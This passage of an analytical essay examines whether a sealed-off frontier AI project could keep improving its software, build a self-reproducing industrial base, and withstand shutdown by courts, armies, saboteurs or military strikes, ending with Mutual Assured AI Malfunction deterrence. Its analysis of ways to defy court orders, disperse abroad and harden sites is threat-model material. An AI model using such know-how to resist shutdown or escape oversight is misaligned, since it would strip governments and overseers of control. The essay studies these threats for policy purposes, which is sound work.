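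The evidence for scale dependence has a large gap, however. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. They also left out post-training, the tuning that turns a raw model into a useful one. Epoch AI's review, published in early 2026, notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Ho attributes mainly to better data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also far outscores GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test with similar training compute, a gain that works out at 2 to 5 times a year.

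If the recent gains come from better data, a frozen project might be able to continue them, but it would need a source of that data. AI companies spend billions on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A cutoff that covered services would stop those purchases. The project would then have to generate its own text and build its own practice tasks, which takes chips and labour but no deliveries.

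Davidson, who studies software-driven growth at Forethought, lowers his estimate of research returns when hardware is fixed, because each increase in scale gave past researchers new easy discoveries, which a project with fixed hardware would not get. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible offset. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. A project that could not add chips would instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. That seems likely to help somewhat, but nobody has tried it at the frontier.

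A project with a fixed stock of chips can also still make its training runs larger. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A project with the same split could put all of its research and development compute into one run and train with ten times as much as before, which is about a year and a half of growth at the recent pace. But it could do this only once, and its experiments would have to stop during that run.

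### Can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers use chips to test ideas, and small tests aren't always enough, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. If AI systems took over the research, a project could suddenly have millions of researchers sharing the same chips for experiments. How much they would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, written σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes and extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below one, they are complements and the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are.

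Economists usually model this with the formula

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is research effort, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. Both inputs are set to 1 at the cutoff, so F is also 1. After that, labour grows while compute stays fixed.

If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and F = (½ + ½√L)², so research effort grows without limit as labour increases. A hundred times as much labour raises research effort 30-fold, and 10,000 times as much raises it about 2,550-fold.

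If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and F = 2/(1 + 1/L). Multiplying labour by 100 raises research effort from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it to 2. This limit is proportional to K, so it falls as the experimental chips wear out.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and checked how far each company shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, which means compute and labour are easy to substitute. When they assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,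 and if σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The same data support both answers because a unit of computation became much cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but when they calculate the price of compute differently, the basic estimate drops to 0.89, below the dividing line. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second model depends on.

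Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the bottleneck is weaker than economic data suggest. If σ were about 0.7 in AI research, as it is in US manufacturing, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds limits below tenfold implausible, since brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of software. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of having smarter ones. His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which puts the limit at 32-fold or higher.

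Davidson also argues that as algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. A sceptic would reply that only frontier-sized experiments count. Davidson answers that the number of those the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress did not slow. This answer is much weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because the growth in the size of training runs could have kept measured progress up while experiments became scarcer. The argument about smarter researchers holds up better.

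Even with a low limit, AI labour could speed up research at first. The project would slow down later because ideas get harder to find.

### The strength of the feedback loop

If AI systems do the research, each software gain makes the researchers better, and their work produces further gains. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

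return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They take the first to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third they use 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by e raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

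The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Anthropic staff reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also note that the effect of each point seems to be increasing. METR found in a test that AI agents speeding up a small model's training ran out of cheap improvements after a few thousand dollars of computation.

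The comparison with 15 per cent depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, which is disputed. If it improved by a factor of 10 a year, as Ho guesses, and the other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent and the loop would already exceed it. If it improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, as the small-scale experiments suggest, the threshold would be about 42 per cent.

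A cut-off project only needs its software to improve faster than its chips fail, which is much easier than making software progress accelerate. If the return to research is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. In that case, if research effort stayed at its level on the day of the cutoff, efficiency would rise by a fixed amount each year instead of tripling. It would go from 1 at the cutoff to 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three.

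The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its level at the cutoff, assuming the project loses 10 per cent of its chips a year.

| Software after the cutoff | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps tripling | 2.7 | 20 | 147 |
| Better AI raises research effort by 9 per cent a point | 2.2 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Research effort stays constant | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

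With constant research effort, effective compute would peak after about nine years at 4.4 times its starting level. It would then decline, because by then software would be improving more slowly than chips were failing. If research effort shrank along with the chips, the peak would come after six years at 3.3 times the starting level. With the feedback loop at 9 per cent a point, the peak would come after about 21 years. These are rough illustrations, and a strict version of the min(A, T) model would give a worse result than any of them.

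### How much a cutoff would slow improvement

In all four rows, the project keeps improving for at least five years, but by the fifth year the rows differ more than thirtyfold. The cutoff also breaks another loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, because the project could still earn the money but could no longer spend it on hardware.

The two sides of the debate about explosive growth are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15 per cent. Both estimates assume that AI has automated AI research, and neither rests on much data. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate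 rests on weaker evidence than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour or twice the compute.

The gains could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, and more slowly at broader work. A sealed-off project might then become excellent at training models but still be unable to replace its chips, so it would not reach the growth threshold.

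## What must a project produce to keep expanding?

Better software can keep raising a project's capability for years after a cutoff, even as the project's stock of chips shrinks. To add physical capacity as well, the project needs industries that supply one another with materials, tools and parts. Whether it can expand depends on how fast these industries can grow as a whole and whether any are missing.

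### Closure

Closure is the degree to which a production system makes the inputs it needs to reproduce itself. A robot factory, for example, needs motors. Motors need magnets and copper wire, wire needs a mill, and the mill needs bearings, electricity and a building. A project that makes all these things, along with the machines that make them, has a fully closed system. If it buys only the bearings, the system is almost fully closed when measured by cost, but production still stops when the bearings run out.

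A project also needs more workers to keep expanding. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that labour has always been the main limit on physical production, because machines can get cheaper but nobody can manufacture workers. In his scenario, AI can do any human job, including operating robots, so the economy can build its own workforce. A human-run project can survive without such a workforce, but it cannot double its staff every year, so it would have to automate before its industry could grow quickly in isolation.

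### The von Neumann growth rate

How fast a closed system can grow depends on what each industry needs from the others. In the 1930s Wassily Leontief devised input-output tables to record this. They show how much each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for instance, include electricity and ore. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

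John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could expand. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand when it reinvests all its output. It is easiest to calculate for an economy with a single good that serves as both material and machinery. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of the good and requires b dollars of machinery, which wears out at a rate of d a year. After paying for materials, each dollar of machinery yields (1 − a)/b dollars of new goods a year. Some of those goods replace worn-out machinery and the rest add to it, so the growth rate is

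g = (1 − a)/b − d

If a is 0.5, b is 1 and d is 0.1, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.4 a year. If production needed five times as much machinery, the rate would be zero, because all the output left after supplying materials would go to replacing worn-out machinery. With ten times as much machinery, the rate would be −0.05, and the economy would shrink even if nobody consumed anything.

A project with a rate of zero therefore only survives, while one with a positive rate can either grow or stay the same size and spend its surplus on something else. In the first example, the project could spend 40 cents of every dollar of output on running models for its users and still maintain its stock of machinery.

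This puts the thresholds for survival and growth close together, since any project that produces more than it needs for replacements could use the surplus to expand. But a project may be able to survive without being able to grow if it cannot copy part of its system. The imaginary project with a dam and a small chip factory might replace every part of both for centuries, but its river may have no site for a second dam.

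With many goods, the same bookkeeping applies to each one. Let x be the list of every industry's output. A is the table of materials used up per dollar of output, D the table of replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the table of equipment required. If nobody consumes or exports anything, all output goes on materials, replacements and new equipment:

x = Ax + Dx + B × (growth of x)

When every industry grows at the same rate g, the growth of x is gx, and the equation becomes

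(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the amount of each good left after materials and replacements, and the right side is the amount that goes into new equipment. The von Neumann rate is the largest g for which the two sides balance with every industry's output above zero. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate.

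### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this calculation to the US economy, using government tables for 2017 that cover 398 sectors. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same. He adds robots and computing as two extra industries. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 rests on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

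The table shows how the yearly growth rate falls as Binder adds costs. In the middle column, plants run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. In the right-hand column, they never stop, which is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects an autonomous economy to fall between the two.

| Costs included | Day and night, with stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
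| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything but consumption included, the economy grows at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling every 9 to 14 months. These figures include Binder's revision of 9 May 2026, which made his assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and lowered the growth rates moderately. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save.

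Rates like these are far above today's growth of a few per cent. Binder argues that growth is slow now because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. Extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them, but if factories could make their own workers, reinvesting nearly everything would be worthwhile.

In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, while robot manufacturing takes only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the table's second row would drop from 0.79 to 0.46 and the economy would take a year and a half to double instead of ten or eleven months, although Binder regards these costs as a minor matter.

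The source of energy makes a similar difference. Switching to nuclear power lowers the rate from the same 0.79 to 0.50, and switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage lowers it to 0.45, at the costs projected for 2030. A commenter objected that four hours of storage was not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. A sealed-off project without its own gas field or coal mine would therefore probably grow at less than the headline rates.

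Davidson and Hadshar similarly estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) grants that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and the debate between Cotra and Lee shows how uncertain the timing of full automation is.

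### Starting from the wrong mix of industries

Today's economy could not grow at these rates straight away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder models the shift with a simplified table of 71 sectors, keeping consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal output double within months because current production is far below what rapid growth requires. Utilities, chiefly electricity, are the slowest important sector to expand because they are already large and need a lot of capital.

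If plants keep their present hours, utility output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 1.9 years later. If they run day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the second another 1.4. Construction delays lengthen these times. Binder thinks a robot economy might need half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment, which would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. With a one-year delay and 70 per cent of output going to consumption, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

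An AI developer would start much further from the right mix of industries than the United States does. It has access to data centres, which make up 0.5 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but owns hardly any steelworks or machine-tool plants. After a cutoff, it would have to build those industries with whatever it had while its existing equipment wore out. Binder's range of 2.4 to 4.3 years is therefore optimistic for a single project, even one whose AI systems could do every job.

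### Setting the outside contribution to zero

Binder also offers a simpler model, in which investors divert part of the existing economy's output into a new, fully automated sector. If the sector has capital K, grows at the von Neumann rate g from its own output and receives I a year from outside, then

growth of K = gK + I

and if it starts with K0, after t years it has

K(t) = K0 × e^(gt) + (I/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

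The size of the contribution mainly affects how soon the sector becomes large. If investors put in 13 per cent of US output each year, which is about what the country now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve years.

A supply cutoff sets I to zero, which removes the second term and leaves K0 × e^(gt). Suppose a project has $100 billion of capital, receives deliveries worth $20 billion a year, and g is 0.59. After five years it would have $2.5 trillion with the deliveries and $1.9 trillion without them, so the cutoff would have set it back by less than six months.

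That result would make a cutoff almost useless against a project with its own industry, but it assumes that the deliveries are more of what the project already makes. If they include one essential input that the project cannot make, g will not stay at 0.59. Each industry in an input-output model needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so production stops when one is missing, whether that input accounts for half the cost or a thousandth of it. Growth continues after a cutoff only if the project makes at least some of every essential input itself.

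A project can put off the problem by stockpiling the input, but expansion uses up the stock faster. If the stock would last S years at the present rate of use, and use grows at rate g, it actually lasts

T = ln(1 + gS)/g

At a growth rate of 0.59, a ten-year stock runs out after 3.3 years and a twenty-year stock after 4.3. If the project stopped expanding, the stocks would last the full ten or twenty years. A project that lacks one input may therefore have to choose between growing and making its stock of that input last longer.

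A small supply that keeps coming is more useful than a large stock. Binder makes this point about labour, arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take on that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years. A component would allow the same growth if the project could get 20 times as much of it as it now uses, but there is no such slack once the supply has fallen to zero.

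Substitutes also help, because with them a shortage slows growth instead of stopping it. An aluminium cable with about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one can carry the same current and weighs half as much. Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they store about a tenth of the magnetic energy, so motors that use them perform much worse.

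### From a national economy to one project

Losing access to a few cheap, minor components can nearly stop a major industry, even in one of the world's largest and most varied economies. China makes about 90 per cent of the world's permanent magnets, and when it stopped selling rare-earth magnets to the United States in the spring of 2025, the American car industry came close to shutting down, according to the Hoover Institution's *Chokepoints and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*. Later that year China cut off a fairly simple type of chip that carmakers also needed.

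Binder's growth rates do not show dependencies of this kind, because he assumes a closed economy without testing whether it is closed. Using coarser tables with 45 sectors, he calculates a rate of 0.64 for New Zealand and 0.54 for the United States. New Zealand does not make advanced chips, and nobody would expect it to double its output every 13 months under a blockade. The rate describes how fast its industries could grow if all of them could expand at home. A calculation for a single AI project would have the same flaw unless somebody first checked, product by product, that the project could make everything in the table.

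Binder holds trade constant in his model of the transition. The country keeps importing what it imports now, while new production comes from domestic capacity. This is reasonable for a country at peace, but a cut-off project would lose its existing imports on the first day, and those might include machines that the new factories need.

The equations also allow industries of any size, so a project with a thousandth of America's capital could have every industry America has, at a thousandth of the size, and grow just as fast. In practice, a leading-edge chip factory would not work at a thousandth of its normal size. A small project must build some plants far larger than it needs or, like the dam project, settle for cruder products.

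### The dispute over chips

Chips are the most likely missing piece. A commenter under Binder's series thought that doubling advanced chip output every year with current technology might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, though probably not enough to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that his rates describe an economy already arranged for growth. There, he argued, chips would be a small share of capital even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and a planner could make up for long lead times by building more chip capacity. He also doubted that chips would delay the transition to such an economy, but said that he had not looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

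The commenter was not persuaded, and thought everything depended on whether massive spending could make up for the difficulty of expanding a very complex industry with long lead times. Even if chips were not the bottleneck at the first doubling, they might become it at the fourth.

The worry about hidden bottlenecks is well founded. Haramboure, Guilhoto and colleagues used international input-output tables to trace who depends on whom for chips in *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Value Chain* (2022). They had to separate semiconductors from a broad electronics industry, and they listed the level of aggregation and dependencies on machinery among the weaknesses of the data. Binder's tables are much finer, but his capital figures come from about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 sectors takes its industry's average. A chip factory therefore gets the same capital-to-output ratio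 as the rest of computer and electronics manufacturing, although it needs far more elaborate equipment than a laptop assembly plant.

Binder has since given each sector its own construction delay, with extra time for commissioning chip factories. The estimated growth rate is now 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 under his simpler treatment of delays. This is some evidence against the commenter, but the new estimate assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, that builders match the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated, and that the machines for the new factories exist.

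The last assumption matters most for a cut-off project. A planner who controls a whole economy can order more chip factories early, but a project can't expand a lithography-machine industry it doesn't have. Countries have the same problem. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and adviser to TSMC, said in a Hoover Institution interview that no one country dominates the chip supply chain.

Even a project with all the right machines would need time to learn to use them. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that thousands of process steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands. Even with perfect analysis by an AI, engineers would still have to run real wafers through the factory to see how defects arise.

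A project could do without the machines that are hardest to make by producing older, cruder chips. It would then need more chips and more electricity for the same computation, so it would grow more slowly. Binder concedes that growth could slow a lot if AI labour needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, though he expects efficiency to improve quickly. A project may therefore have to accept slower growth to become a closed system, or depend on outsiders for advanced chips.

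Old methods have an advantage in other industries because they used more labour and less machinery, and robots would make labour cheap. Binder estimates that a mix of old and new methods, plus savings such as doing without offices, could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year. But when he combines American production methods from 1947 onwards, he has to add robots and computing from 2017 to the earlier economies, which could not have built either.

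### Davidson's calculation for a single company

Davidson's Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world ends with the case of a single company. If the company gained a monopoly on frontier AI, it would control nearly all the world's capacity for intellectual work, but it would still need to get factories, machines and robots before a rival caught up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. The company could not buy more than that even by spending $1 trillion a year, so it would have to use the capital it had to produce more.

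Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world owns. He would bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI, when he expects doubling to take about a year. At that pace, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, and the rest of the world would be growing too.

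In a later edit, Davidson called the monthly doubling more plausible if the company starts after a software intelligence explosion (runaway progress from automated AI research). Binder offers some physical support for that rate, calculating that a solar power system designed for quick copying could double in ten days to a month, even counting the factories that build it. That would require decades' worth of engineering advances. He also thinks robots and chips could well take longer because their supply chains are much longer.

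The calculation treats the company's capital as a single quantity, so it leaves out missing industries. One trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of the US capital stock in Binder's model. If the company bought a proportional slice of American industry, it would still lack the suppliers that America lacks. It would do better to spend the money on one working copy of each missing industry, and it could not keep doubling on its own until all of them worked.

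## Can a project withstand an attempt to shut it down by force?

A project's mines, factories and data centres stand on some country's territory. Even a project that no longer needs suppliers has to stop others from seizing, switching off or blowing up its sites. The difficulty depends mostly on who the attacker is.

### Who might try

Police with a court order are the least violent attackers, and today's AI companies have almost no defence against them. A judge could order a project's cloud provider or electricity supplier to cut it off, without officers entering the building. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Cormac Watters, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, says a key question for customers in the Gulf is who has "the big kill switch". To defy a court, a project would need its own power supply, workers willing to break the law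 (or robots to replace them) and a way to keep out first the police and then the army.

The host state's army can control the roads, the airspace and the grid around a site. It can storm the building or wait outside. If it waits, a project below the survival threshold lasts only until its reserves run out. A government that wants the chips and models intact might well prefer to wait.

A rival state is more likely to begin in secret. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), insiders cause breaches five times as often as outsiders do, yet no general US federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the computers of a small Massachusetts utility. US officials concluded that hackers in the wider campaign had kept access to American networks for at least five years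 so that China could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. A rival could also tamper with components before they are delivered, since American firms buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China. A project that made its own components would avoid that risk, which is one way self-sufficiency directly improves defence.

An open military strike requires no insider or network access, but it is much harder to deny than sabotage, so the attacker has to accept the risk of war. Data centres have guards and fences against intruders but little protection against drones and missiles, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* points out.

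### The 2026 strikes on Amazon and Oracle sites

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks that had begun the day before. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. According to Amazon's account, reported by Fortune (2026), drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

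Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more separate data centres, which back one another up. This protects customers from a local accident such as a fire. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once and impaired one in Bahrain. A customer whose backup was in a neighbouring zone could lose both copies. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, taking the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports a later cruise-missile strike on the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media claimed was destroyed.

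Recovery took much longer than Amazon first suggested. At the end of April, Amazon expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, it announced that some data was permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In one of the three UAE zones, Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored nowhere else, and it was still working on the other two zones. In Bahrain, it could not restore any data that customers had kept only in that region. Amazon gave no date for reopening either region and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

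Most customers kept working anyway. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon began advising customers to move their systems out of Bahrain after the first zone failed, and that most had done so by the time the second failed. They restored their systems from backups in other countries, where Amazon could rent them working machines.

About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might target. Oracle has kept expanding in the region. Watters told The National in October that the company had added a couple of sites in the previous six months and would add more, but that it was reluctant to say where they all were.

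These events are only a rough guide to how an AI project would fare. The outage lasted so long partly because of the repairs needed and partly because Amazon had little reason to rush expensive servers back to a place that Iran might hit again. Iran also had many other targets and was not trying to destroy every copy of one organisation's systems. A great power with that aim would probably do far more damage. Still, a few drones put large facilities owned by one of the world's richest companies out of service for more than half a year.

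### Physical protection

Keeping intruders out is cheap by the industry's standards. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences for its AI data centres by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion on additional capacity. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) lists blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, vehicle barriers and patrol robots among the usual measures. Companies can add many of them to existing buildings.

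Protection against bombs and missiles costs more. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that a new hardened underground data centre costs over $2,000 a square foot in the United States, about twice as much as a surface one. For a data centre of average size, the shelter alone might cost $200 million. The chips in a frontier facility cost far more than that, so time may be the bigger obstacle. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, while a surface site takes one and a half to three. A company racing its rivals may not want to wait. Once built, the bunker is harder to cool, repair and enlarge, and it still needs electricity.

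Air defence is the alternative to digging. Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that the Gulf states have long defended, and that the question is whether governments will protect data centres too. But each attack uses up interceptor missiles, and few countries make the advanced ones. If a site has 200 interceptors and fires two at each incoming drone, it can stop at most 100 drones. Joe Dominguez, the head of the power company Constellation, spoke to Axios of a $5,000 drone destroying a $20 billion facility. At that price, an attacker could exhaust the site's interceptors with $500,000 worth of drones. Guns and jammers are cheaper to use against slow drones, but they are little help against ballistic missiles. A project that relies on interceptors therefore needs a supplier that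 keeps delivering during the attack, or its own factory.

### Dispersal

No single strike can stop a project spread across many sites, provided the sites are far enough apart. Amazon's zones were separate enough to survive a fire in one of them, but the same drones could reach them all. The UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). That would make the campus harder to destroy in one attack, but every site would still be within Iran's range.

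Moving abroad avoids this problem. Watters describes a "digital embassy", in which a provider can move a customer's systems to another country while the customer's own government keeps legal authority over them. He thinks this is already feasible for companies with sites around the world, though banks and some other customers would need their regulators' approval.

Copying a model is quick and cheap, but the hardware to run it on is expensive. A fully duplicated data centre has two complete sets of power, cooling and AI equipment, so it costs roughly twice as much, and half of it may sit idle. According to the American Security Project, only 1 per cent of American data-centre space is available. Amazon's customers could move because other regions had room, but a frontier developer that lost its largest site might not find enough room elsewhere.

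Dispersal would be much easier for a project whose only goal was survival. The invented project with 100,000 chips needs only 11 megawatts for its minimum operation. An ordinary data centre can draw 20 megawatts or more, so the operation could fit into one or be spread over several. The Modern War Institute counts more than ten thousand data centres worldwide. Dispersal makes a project harder to bomb but no less dependent on outsiders.

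### Rebuilding

A project can also accept losses and replace them, but it has to finish new sites at least as fast as the attacker destroys old ones. If the attacker destroys one site a month and a surface data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, the project must have 18 to 36 under construction at all times, and the attacker can hit those too. With today's building times, rebuilding can make up for an occasional strike but not for a sustained campaign.

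New buildings also need new chips, and other countries control who gets them. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), G42 and Core42, the UAE's two main AI computing companies, can buy advanced American chips without an export licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies or Washington decides otherwise. If a strike destroyed their chips after this exemption ended, they would need a licence from the American government to buy American replacements. The war has also disrupted deliveries, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some construction in the Gulf.

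A self-sufficient project could do much better. In the growth calculation, damage from attacks works like faster wear, so it is subtracted from the growth rate. If an automated economy would grow at 0.59 a year in peacetime and attacks destroyed its capital evenly at a rate of 0.3 a year, it would still grow at 0.29 a year. But an attacker would look for the one plant whose products all the others need rather than spread the damage evenly, and a small project may have only one plant of each kind.

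### Deterrence and state protection

The remaining option is to make an attacker afraid of the consequences. A project with no weapons has to rely on a state to do this, usually the one it is in. This protection can cost little and start immediately, because the state already has an army. The Modern War Institute expects that American data centres in the US and Chinese data centres in China will be safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

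Protection is less reliable abroad. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned AI infrastructure in other countries. Protection may also make the protector's enemies hostile to the project. Iran attacked Bahrain and the UAE partly because they host American military bases. In October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened governments and companies in the region that gave money, land or energy to AI firms he considered complicit in attacks on Iran.

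State protection is an outside supply that the state can withdraw or make conditional, and it does not protect a project from that state. A project could try to acquire its own means of retaliation, such as the ability to launch damaging cyberattacks, but a government that discovered this would have a much stronger reason to use military force against the project.

The table compares the four defences against each attacker, assuming a project with today's technology.

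| Attacker | Physical protection | Dispersal | Rebuilding | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police with a court order | Little use, because staff, utilities and cloud firms obey | Helps if copies run in other countries | A court can forbid it | Little use |
| Host state's army | Buys time until stocks run out | Helps only abroad | Little use, because the army holds the land | Needs weapons or a foreign protector |
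| Rival state's sabotage | Guards, staff checks and secure software help a lot | Helps unless every site has the same weakness | Works once staff find the fault | Weak if the culprit stays hidden |
| Open military strike | Works better against drones than heavy weapons | Helps if sites lie outside the attacker's range | Too slow against a sustained campaign | Probably the best protection |

A company with good guards and the backing of a nuclear power may therefore be fairly safe from foreign missiles, but a judge in its home country could quickly order it to close.

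### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want the largest AI projects to stay below the defensibility threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, presents deterrence as one of three parts of the paper's strategy, alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness.

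*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that a state with sole access to superintelligence, and so to superhuman scientists and engineers, could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. The most likely route to superintelligence, in this argument, is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy. A recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and could also produce a system that nobody controls. Other states would therefore have strong reasons to stop it.

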